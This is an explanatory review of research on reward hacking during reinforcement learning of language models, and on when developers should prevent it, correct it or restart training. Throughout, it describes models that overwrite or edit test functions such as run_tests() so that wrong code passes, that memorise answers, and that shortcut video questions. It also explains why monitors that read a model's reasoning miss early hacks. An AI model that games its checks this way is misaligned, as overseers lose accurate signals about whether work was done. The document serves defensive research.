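# When to act against reward hacking in training: prevention throughout, correction at the end, or restarting from an earlier checkpoint

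## Where reward hacking enters training, and the three times to act

An AI model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, without doing what the task's designers intended. A model learning to program, for instance, may discover that it can pass a test by rewriting the test. This happens in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models can act against reward hacking from the start of training, wait and correct the finished model, or go back to a copy saved before the behaviour spread and train again. The best choice depends mostly on whether a model can unlearn a hack as easily as it learned it.

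### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) that the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. The team also released 380 checkpoints from the training of six models, the largest of which is the example used here.

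Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. This model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with more reasoning, more code and longer documents. In both stages the only measure of success is how well the model predicts text, so there is no task to cheat at.

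In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of good answers, often from a stronger model, and train their own model to reproduce them. Much of what the model learns this way is the form of a good answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose queries, before any fine-tuning, were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check in the same way. The score stayed flat, so RL had no signal to learn from until fine-tuning taught the model to produce attempts that were worth grading.

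In RL on scored tasks, the model attempts a problem and a verifier (a program, or sometimes a second model) scores the result. Each complete attempt sampled from the current model is called a rollout. Each training step collects a batch of rollouts and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of their largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model. *What Broke & Why* compares RL to "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that it reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one the model never makes. This applies to hacks too, so a hack has to appear in some rollout before training can strengthen it.

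The last stage is some form of alignment training, in which developers shape how helpful the model is, what it refuses and how it talks to users. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes the training after pretraining as a chain of checkpoints, each the starting point of the next, with a safety alignment stage between the last checkpoint and deployment. The classic method for alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then use RL to train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

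The order of these stages varies. The K2 Team finished with a round of SFT to address gaps found in testing the merged model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that puts preference tuning, a less resource-intensive relative of learning from human feedback, before RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL to make its R1 model, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it finished with an RL stage that added rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rewards for correct reasoning. Developers also go through the sequence more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in production they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, which makes training closer to a continuing process than to a procedure with a last step. "The end of training" is therefore a somewhat loose notion, since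 the model a team corrects today may be the starting point for next month's RL.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Reward hacking enters mainly at the RL stage, because a score determines what the model learns there, and that score can be wrong. This score is called the proxy reward, while the true reward measures whether the model actually did the task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) draws an exact distinction between the proxy reward and the true reward. Its testbed uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model works with an answer file and a test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression reaches the original target and uses each number exactly once. A reward hack is a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model can produce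 one by changing the target to something easy or by editing the test so that it always returns True. The experimenters don't train on the true reward and compute it only to count hacks. In most real tasks, developers can't count hacks this way because the true reward is expensive or takes human judgment, which is also why they train on a proxy.

Reward hacking can also enter training before RL, through the fine-tuning demonstrations. Khalifa and colleagues took theirs from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. They applied the customary filter, keeping every demonstration that passed the test. Successful cheats pass the test by definition, so they stayed in, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining demonstrations were hacks.

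### A coding task with a hole in it

The clearest case for thinking about timing, and the running example here, is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Before training, the model could solve about 20% of these per attempt. Each prompt mentions in passing that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment's own run_tests() contains the genuine tests, but if the model's answer defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real one and the environment calls it instead. The prompt does not invite the model to do this.

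The reward is 0.5 for code that compiles and a further 3.0 for passing the check. Wong and colleagues sort responses into five categories. For code that compiles, the rewards are these:

| Response | Passes the genuine tests? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 3.5 |
| Correct, but also replaces run_tests() | Yes | 3.5 |
| Reward hack: replaces run_tests() and passes only its own version | No | 3.5 |
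| Attempted hack: replaces run_tests() but fails its own version too | No | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | 0.5 |

A model that rewrites the check thus gets the same reward of 3.5 that an honest solution would, without solving anything. The replacement can be crude. Some of the functions that Qwen3-4B wrote contain only a return statement. Others print the test values without comparing them to anything, or contain wrong expected answers that match the model's own wrong solution. In the final evaluation, the function's name varies among eleven alternatives, so that a model that merely has a habit of writing run_tests() does not count as hacking.

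The hacking rate is the share of rollouts that are reward hacks, the third row of the table. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, and onset has that meaning here wherever a number is needed. Wong and colleagues instead count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct responses, or once the model has become much worse at the task than it was before training. The two criteria can give different results on a hard problem set. For example, a run with 20% hacks and 15% correct answers is hacking by Wong and colleagues' test but has not reached onset.

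A low hacking rate is not enough for success either, since a model that has learned nothing will not hack. Wong and colleagues therefore also measure how many problems the trained model solves with the hole closed, and compare the result with that of a model trained without the hole.

### How the score becomes a change in the model

Wong and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the same algorithm that DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A raw score is a poor guide to what a model should learn, because a 3.5 on a problem that the model always solves carries no news. GRPO therefore has the model attempt the same problem many times and grades each rollout against the others. In both projects the group has 16 rollouts. If rollout *i* receives reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

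$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain, the algorithm assigns the same advantage to every token of the rollout. (A further term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.)

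In the coding task, suppose that 15 of the 16 rollouts on a hard problem compile and fail, earning 0.5 each, and one replaces run_tests() and earns 3.5. The mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the hack has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If one of the failures were instead an honest solution, it and the hack would both earn 3.5 and have an advantage of about +2.6. The rule cannot distinguish them. The hack's advantage is largest when honest solutions are rare, which is one reason why hard problems favour hacks.

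Bay and Yearick also discuss groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. There σ is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. They have in mind problems the model always or never solves, but the same is true of a problem on which all 16 rollouts hack. Each earns 3.5, so the reward on that problem pushes the model neither toward hacking nor away from it. To return to honest solutions there, the model needs pressure from another source, such as a repaired check, a penalty, or other training data.

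### Prevention, late correction and restart

Prevention means having a countermeasure in force before reward hacking begins, whether it starts before RL or runs throughout it. Deng and colleagues describe the usual routine as a loop in which researchers find hacks in the rollouts, intervene, and watch for new ones. They distinguish hardening the environment from intervening in training. Hardening a coding task would mean closing the loophole, for instance by running the genuine tests where the model's code cannot modify them. Intervening in training leaves the loophole open but changes what the model learns from exploiting it. Wong and colleagues use a monitor (a classifier or second model) to flag suspected hacks, then either subtract a penalty from the reward or drop the flagged rollout from the update. The method in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) acts one step after the reward, by altering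 the advantage.

Preventing reward hacking is worth some effort if a learned hack is hard to remove. But the developer has to make that effort in every run, including those in which no hack would have spread. Prevention also assumes that someone can recognise a hack, or at least a suspicious rollout, before knowing which loophole the model will find.

In late correction, the developer trains the model to the end, looks at what it has learned, and then trains it further to remove the hacking. In the running example, this might mean fine-tuning on honest solutions after the 400 steps of RL, or continuing RL with the genuine tests out of the model's reach. If hacks are easy to remove, waiting saves effort, because only the runs that went wrong need correction and the developer can target the hack that actually appeared instead of guessing in advance. But a low hacking rate on the problems used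 for the correction is not enough to show that the hack is gone. The model might still hack on other tasks, or start again when a later round of RL offers a similar loophole, so late correction has to be judged on those cases too.

A restart means returning to a checkpoint from before onset and training again with the flaw fixed or a countermeasure added, since otherwise the same flaw would still be there to exploit. Like prevention, it assumes that a learned hack is hard to remove. It also assumes that the earlier weights are free of the hack, or nearly so, and the developer must accept losing the training done since. By the time half of the rollouts hack, training has been rewarding hacks for some number of steps, so the last checkpoint before onset may not be clean. And if the hack came from the fine-tuning demonstrations, as it could have in Khalifa and colleagues' testbed, returning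 to the first step of RL does not go back far enough.

The choice between waiting and acting early therefore depends mainly on how persistent a hack is, which may vary with how long the run has rewarded it. A hack rewarded for ten steps may be much easier to remove than one rewarded for three hundred. If so, a developer could rely on correcting the hack only if they caught it early.

Developers can also combine the schedules. Restarting under a monitor is prevention on the second attempt, and Wong and colleagues tried something very close to it. They trained a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) on rollouts from three runs that had hacked, then repeated those runs from the beginning with the probe as monitor. A team that monitors throughout can also keep checkpoints in case the monitor fails, and still correct the model at the end. Any hacking that remains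 by then is hacking that the monitor missed or did too little to discourage, so correcting it is a different problem from correcting a model trained without a monitor.

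## How a rare exploit becomes the usual behaviour

A reward hack spreads in four stages. The model produces one by chance, the hack scores higher than other attempts at the same problem, the update makes similar hacks more likely, and the change carries over to other problems. Any of these stages can be slow or fail to happen, and their speed determines how much time a developer has between the first hack and onset. The evidence comes from small open models, mostly between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the step counts below are a better guide to the shape of the process than to its length in a commercial run.

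### The first hack and its advantage

Suppose the model replaces run_tests() in one rollout out of a thousand at the start of training. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, each step samples 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems, so the chance that a step contains at least one hack is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. The whole run of 400 steps samples 102,400 rollouts, so even a hack with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about once on average. A hack is likely to be absent from the whole run only if it is much rarer than that.

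What happens next depends on the rest of the group. With a reward of 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing it, the advantage formula has a simple form. If *k* of the *n* rollouts in a group pass, the mean reward is *k*/*n* and the standard deviation is √(*k*(*n* − *k*))/*n*, so each passing rollout has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

and each failing rollout has −√(*k*/(*n* − *k*)). Rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 give the same values, since the normalisation removes the scale, so a lone hack among 15 failures again gets about 3.9, which is √15. A hack in a group with 8 honest solutions is one of nine passing rollouts, and it gets √(7/9), or about 0.9. Other groups of 16 work out as follows:

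| Hacks | Honest solutions | Failures | Advantage of each hack | Sum over all hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column better indicates how strongly the update pushes towards hacking. A hack's advantage is largest when it is the only one in its group, but the hacks' total advantage keeps growing until they make up half of the group. Hacking should therefore speed up as it spreads, and the push should fade only when nearly every attempt at a problem is a hack.

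Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted RL training, found this pattern in the experiments described in its post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under constraints such as "no commas", and added a bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The share of texts containing "silver" stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. In every run where the model learned the hack, the variance of the bonus within groups peaked within two steps of the share reaching half, and fell back towards zero once nearly every text contained the word.

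An honest solution gets the same advantage as a hack in its group. If a group contains eight honest solutions and one hack, the update pushes eight times as hard towards solving the problem as towards hacking.

Wong and colleagues ran a small test of this reasoning by giving partial credit for each test case passed, which raises a group's mean reward and so should lower the advantage of a hack. The first 50 hacks in these runs got a lower average advantage than under all-or-nothing scoring, and more steps passed between the first hack and the point where hacking took over. But the delay was not statistically significant, and these runs ended up hacking about as much as the all-or-nothing runs.

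### Whether a hack can be too rare to matter

Prime Intellect's researchers also varied how often the model produced the hack before training. They asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when the run ended after 100 steps.

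They conclude that no rarity threshold is safe and that rarity only delays a hack. This holds for the range they tested, but the three rarest words have starting rates that match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the measurements are too coarse to show much about how speed depends on rarity at the lowest rates. In a run of fixed length, a hack that spreads slowly enough also won't become common before training ends. A developer can't rely on this without knowing how rare the hack is, and the starting rate can rise as the model becomes more capable. Fine-tuning can raise it too, and Khalifa and colleagues found that RL then amplified the hacking that their fine-tuning data had seeded.

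### From one problem to the others

The 992 training problems of Wong and colleagues are different puzzles that share one loophole, and the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. An update that makes the model more likely to write a replacement run_tests() on one problem will tend to make it more likely to do so on the rest, including problems where it has never tried it.

Deng and colleagues used recorded training runs to estimate, for each problem, how much reinforcing a hack there raises hacking on other problems. Part of this work used a second loophole, in which the prompt shows a few example tests, asks for the most minimal code, and gives full reward to any program that passes just those examples. Careless code that happened to pass the examples was fairly common. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, yet they became the usual behaviour, so counting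 the most frequent failures before training would have led to the wrong prediction. The problem with the strongest influence on the others had produced a program that returned three memorised answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else.

However, a tendency to hack does not always carry over from one problem to another. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems built to contain 26 kinds of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The team suspected that Qwen3 models do not readily transfer hacking between problems, and a fine-tuning experiment supported this. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B used the 13 kinds it had not seen in fewer than 5% of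 cases, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did so in about 25%. When the prompt asked for hacks, both models used the unseen kinds in about 35% of cases, so they differed more in inclination than in ability.

Wong and colleagues also used a Qwen3 model, and it hacked in every unmonitored run on their standard problems. The most likely explanation is that one trick worked on all 992 problems, so every success reinforced the same few lines of code. With 26 exploits, a success on one problem reinforces a trick that is useless on most of the others, so the model has to learn the more general habit of looking for a weakness in the check. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is a guess.

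### Forecasting onset before a run

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, combines these steps to predict when a run will reach onset before the run starts. Its data come from 325 GRPO runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, covering 33 training recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. A recipe is the combination of starting model, problems and their order, learning rate, and number of rollouts per problem. Most of the runs use the run_tests() loophole. Deng and colleagues define hacks more broadly than Wong and colleagues do. They count any rollout that contains a harmful replacement for run_tests(), even if the replacement fails or the solution is correct, so their count reaches half of rollouts sooner on the same run.

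The simulator ignores the network's weights. For each problem it stores three probabilities, that an attempt is correct, a hack, or something else. Each simulated step draws attempts for the problems that the recipe schedules, scores them against their group as GRPO does, and then changes the probabilities by the rule

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where *S* is the table of probabilities, *B* is the batch of sampled attempts and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has. The term β adds something new, and can raise hacking on a problem whose own attempts contained no hack, which is how the simulator represents spread. Both depend on the outcomes for all the problems in the batch. (The working version applies the rule to changes in the log-odds of each behaviour and smooths them over successive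 steps.) Deng and colleagues fit α and β to recorded runs and then simulate a new recipe many times, because chance in the sampling gives a range of possible onsets.

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under a single recipe, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they also estimated each recipe's onset from five real runs and checked it against five further runs. These estimates were off by 23.5%, evidently because real runs of the same recipe differ a great deal. SimHack also ranked the recipes by risk more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five real runs.

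Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches half, so this recipe probably never led to hacking and its onset was trivial to predict. Without it, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%, so the comparison still holds.

Their data also show that the hacking rate before training does not determine when onset comes. Some starting models that hacked more often took longer to reach onset than models that hardly hacked at all, and the same starting model gave very different trajectories when the experimenters changed the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, a more common word usually took over sooner, but the task, the model and the recipe stayed the same and only the word changed.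 Starting frequency can predict speed under those conditions, but real recipes differ in other ways too. The arithmetic suggests one reason why two models that hack at the same average rate may reach onset at different times. Hacks are reinforced weakly on problems the model can also solve, and strongly on problems it always fails.

Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem and found that reward hacking began earlier with more rollouts. They explain that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. The normalisation adds to this effect, because a lone hack has an advantage of about 7.9 (√63) in a group of 64, compared with about 3.9 (√15) in a group of 16. A developer who raises the number of rollouts to help the model find rare honest solutions also makes it more likely to find rare hacks.

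They then used the simulator to choose an order for the problems. They wrote several orders by hand, had SimHack simulate them, and ran real training with the four most promising. Hacking still appeared, but its onset came 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders. Accuracy before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. This is the model's accuracy at the point where training would stop because hacking had appeared, so the benefit depends on someone noticing the onset and stopping.

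### Difficult problems and the order they come in

If reward hacking takes over when honest solutions are scarce, training on easier problems should make it less likely. Wong and colleagues tested this with three sets of 992 problems, of which Qwen3-4B could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49% per attempt. Hacking emerged in all ten unmonitored runs on the hardest set and in six of ten on the easiest. It began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, slightly more than one pass through the problems. To check whether hacking was only delayed on the easiest set, they extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed.

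Part of the difference may arise because their criterion requires hacks to outnumber correct responses, and an easy set starts with more correct responses. But the direction of the difference matches the arithmetic. At a 20% solve rate, a group of 16 contains about three honest solutions, and a lone hack has an advantage of 1.7. At 49%, the group contains about eight, and the advantage falls to 0.9.

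Deng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. But Wong and colleagues changed which problems were in the training set, while Deng and colleagues changed only their order. Starting with the easy problems leaves the hard ones to arrive together late in training, and Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions are then too rare to compete with whatever hacks the model has discovered. In a mixed batch, groups full of honest solutions push the weights towards solving problems in the same step in which other groups push them towards hacking. A batch of only hard problems has few such groups to counter the push towards hacking.

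Together, the results support adding easier problems and keeping them mixed in throughout the run. Neither team varied both the mix and the order, so this is an inference from separate experiments.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hack also spread faster when the task was too easy. With all the constraints in force and partial credit for each, "silver" reached half of the texts in 58 steps. It took 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every constraint to get any reward, which it almost never did, and 47 when only one trivial constraint counted, which it always satisfied. With the trivial constraint, the honest part of the reward no longer varied between attempts, so the model could learn only from the bonus for "silver". This danger exists only when the hack earns extra reward, which it does not in the run_tests() task. Developers whose scoring adds several components together therefore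 have more reason to worry about easy tasks.

The same experimenters tried to block the hack by adding a constraint that banned the letter "v", and with it the word "silver", but hacking increased. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the ban made the honest part of the task harder, and once honest progress stalled, the bonus was the easier thing to pursue.

### Attempt, retreat and rebound

Hacking can decline before it becomes the usual behaviour. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes this pattern in two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained on LeetCode problems and could rewrite the test function, though no prompt mentioned it. During the first 10 steps or so, a large fraction of rollouts tried to replace the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the replacement tests still made real comparisons, which the models' wrong solutions could not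 pass. In the next 15 steps the attempts became rarer and the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that check nothing, and this soon dominated. The pattern appeared in both models with each of five random seeds.

Two experiments indicate why the models returned to hacking. When the experimenters switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. In the second experiment, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, lowering the cap in stages from 50 to 10. Both models rebounded sooner at lower caps. The cap changed the reward available for honest work without changing the problems, so this experiment is better evidence than the first that scarce honest reward leads to hacking.

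The experimenters also suggest that the honest attempts during the retreat taught the models what a passable answer looks like, which made the later hacks more skilful. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Replacement tests that test something rarely pass, so they earn only the small reward for compiling, and RL makes them rarer. Any replacement that only prints earns the full reward, so RL reinforces it as soon as it appears. The "retreat" would then be the period between a failing hack becoming less common and a rare, working one becoming more common. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

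Either way, a developer who counted only successful hacks would miss the early attempts, and one who counted all attempts would see a reassuring decline just before hacking became the usual behaviour.

### Estimating hacking while it is still rare

The simplest way to measure a rare behaviour is to sample until it appears, but rarer behaviours take more samples. If a hack occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. EleutherAI tried to improve on this with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for the change.

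The team wrote the opening words of a chain of reasoning that leads towards a hack, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it hacked. Then they discounted each hack by how unlikely the model was to have begun that way by itself:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here *E*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* is a hack and 0 otherwise, *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model would write the opening *y*ᵢ unprompted, and *q*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the source of the openings would write it. The method works only if the openings resemble those that precede hacks in practice. To get natural openings, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked answers without reasoning, then had the copy reason before answering and used the first words of its reasoning.

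One experiment estimated how often GPT-OSS-20B would hack as it was fine-tuned on examples of hacks. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the model hacked in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. The estimates approached the true rate only once hacking was common enough to count directly, and some then exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

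The openings failed because they all began with an intention to exploit, and most early hacks did not arise that way. Among 56 hacks at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, exploiting or bypassing anything but still ended in exploitative code. By a later checkpoint the figure was 17%.

The trend of the estimates predicted later hacking better than their size did. Using only the first two or three checkpoints, the team ranked 16 cases by how fast the estimate was rising, and the ranking perfectly separated the exploits that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because most of the cases without hacking came from models trained on unrelated data and only two came from the model trained on hacks. The team also used supervised fine-tuning, so it has not yet shown that the method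 can tell which of two RL runs on the same problems will hack.

### How much warning a developer gets

A method like SimHack's can forecast, before a run, roughly when hacking will begin and which recipe is riskier. It requires recorded runs with the same loophole, a reliable way to label hacks, and, in SimHack's case, 1,024 attempts at every problem by the untrained model, about a million in total. A developer who has all this usually knows the loophole well enough to close it. Forecasts are therefore more useful for loopholes that are known but hard to close, and they don't help with loopholes nobody has found.

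During a run, the chance of catching a hack early depends on how many rollouts someone checks. A hack that occurs in 1% of rollouts appears two or three times in each batch of 256, so a monitor that reads every rollout and recognises the hack will flag it well before onset. A person who reads 20 rollouts per step has an 18% chance of seeing one at each step. The training score gives no warning, because a successful hack raises it. In the coding runs in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the share of solutions passing the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

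Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about its own scoring could give an earlier sign of hacking. At each checkpoint they showed it a fixed set of finished solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness might let a wrong answer through. Other models scored the replies. Before hacking became frequent, the model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests' verdict, and then at reasoning about how to exploit the tests. When a checkpoint scored high on these questions but still hacked little, the model went on to hack heavily later in training, so the scores helped predict hacking while its rate was still low.

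Their example of a single exploit during training agrees with EleutherAI's early hacks. At step 40, the model submitted an object that counts as equal to anything and treated this in its reasoning as a legitimate solution. At step 80 it expressed doubt, and by step 140 it stated that the code did not solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for an intention to cheat would therefore be weakest at the beginning, when a warning is most useful. Comparing what the code does with what the task requires would work better.

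Once a hack starts to spread, there is little time to act. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hack rate rose from near zero to half in about 20 steps. That took about six minutes, since the runs completed 100 steps in under half an hour. Steps take longer in larger runs, but a team that inspects rollouts every 50 steps could find no hacks at one inspection and hacks in most rollouts at the next.

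## Is a learned hack harder to remove than to prevent?

A developer who misses the short period in which a hack becomes common has to deal with a model that already uses it. Waiting is a mistake only if the hack is harder to remove by then, which can mean three things. Removal may be slow, with a countermeasure needing more training steps to bring hacking down to a given rate than it would have needed to keep it there. Removal may make the model worse at the task or require a much stronger penalty. Or removal may be impossible, because no further training makes the model equivalent to one that never learned the hack. A developer can deal with slow removal by correcting for longer, but if removal is impossible, the only option left is to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

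To find out which is true, an experimenter would apply one countermeasure at several points in the same run and change nothing else. Very few have done so. Wong and colleagues compared many monitors but switched each of them on at the first step. Khalifa and colleagues compared filtering the data before fine-tuning with penalties during RL, which changes the kind of countermeasure as well as the time. The most direct test comes from Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*

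### A video model that ignores the order of events

Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about videos. The model earned a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting the answer in the required tag. It can earn this reward without following the video, by guessing from the wording of the question or from a single frame. This counts as reward hacking because the task was meant to require watching the video, but the reward depends only on the answer.

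Xu tested for the shortcut by asking each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. The visual-hacking score is the share of questions the model answers the same way both times. The test set has 640 five-option questions about the order of actions and events, none of which appear in training. A model that answered the shuffled videos at random would score about 0.2, and one that ignored frame order entirely would score 1. The score is not a hacking rate, since an unchanged answer can also be wrong.

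Without a countermeasure, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Xu calls the sharp rise the onset. Before it, the model already gave the same answer to about three quarters of the shuffled videos, so training strengthened a behavior the model largely had, and the onset is not the point at which half of the rollouts became hacks.

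The countermeasure subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \lambda h$$

Here *r*_base is the ordinary reward, and *h* is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an answer in the required tag, the rewards work out as follows:

| Answer | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
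| Correct, changes when the frames are shuffled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, does not change | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 1, a hack earns slightly less than a wrong answer. The formula also penalises a correct answer to any question that can be answered from a single frame, even if the model watched the whole video.

### The same penalty at three times

For the timing experiment, Xu took checkpoints from before, during and after the rise in the unpenalised run, and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The starting scores below come from that run's curve.

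| Penalty begins | Score at the start | Score under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0.75 to 0.78 | Falls to 0.60 by step 50 |
| At onset | Between 0.78 and 0.91 | Falls to about 0.74 to 0.78 |
| After onset | About 0.91 | Stays at about 0.78 to 0.88 |

Xu concludes that there is a critical window around and before onset, and that a developer who waits until the shortcut has consolidated loses much of the penalty's effect. The early penalty did work better, but the final scores exaggerate the difference. The late run started 0.13 to 0.16 higher than the early one and finished 0.18 to 0.28 higher, so between about half and nearly all of the final gap existed before the penalty began. The penalty still lowered the score after onset, but only by 0.03 to 0.13, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 in the early run.

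Another run casts doubt on the window. Xu also trained a model with λ = 1 from the very first step, which should be the best-protected case, but its score climbed to about 0.89, almost as high as without a penalty, before falling to 0.67 in a 150-step run. The run that received the penalty shortly before onset had reached 0.60 after only 50 steps. The two runs differ mainly in the few early steps that the second trained without the penalty, so it is odd that only the first formed the shortcut. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy, which could be due to chance because each condition was run only once, with the same seed.

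The run with the penalty from the start also shows that λ = 1 can reverse a shortcut that has formed, given enough training. The late run had only 50 steps. If it had continued for 150, it might also have fallen to 0.67, or it might have stalled because its shortcut had formed with nothing opposing it. Xu did not extend the run or try the stronger penalty on it. The result is therefore evidence that removal is slow, but 50 steps are too few to establish a "critical window" in the strict sense of a critical learning period, which would require damage that later training does not repair.

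Xu presents the work as a case study of one model family and one penalty design, and claims only that the onset can be abrupt and that timing can matter, not that the step numbers would carry over to other models.

### Why a late penalty might work more slowly

GRPO's update rule gives a reason to expect what Xu found. A group in which every rollout hacks contributes nothing to the update, and a penalty does not change this, because it lowers every rollout's reward by the same amount. The penalty therefore has an effect in fewer groups as hacking nears saturation. If each of 16 rollouts on a problem hacks independently with a probability of 0.5, a group made up entirely of hacks is extremely rare. At 0.95, all 16 hack in 44% of groups, and at 0.99, in 85%.

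Where the model still makes some honest attempts, however, they spread the same way the hack did. A lone honest success among 15 penalised hacks gets the same large advantage that a lone hack among 15 failures got when the model was learning to hack. If this explanation is right, removal slows as honest attempts become rarer, so a hack should take longer to remove the longer training has rewarded it. The three starting points in the video experiment are consistent with this but too few to confirm it.

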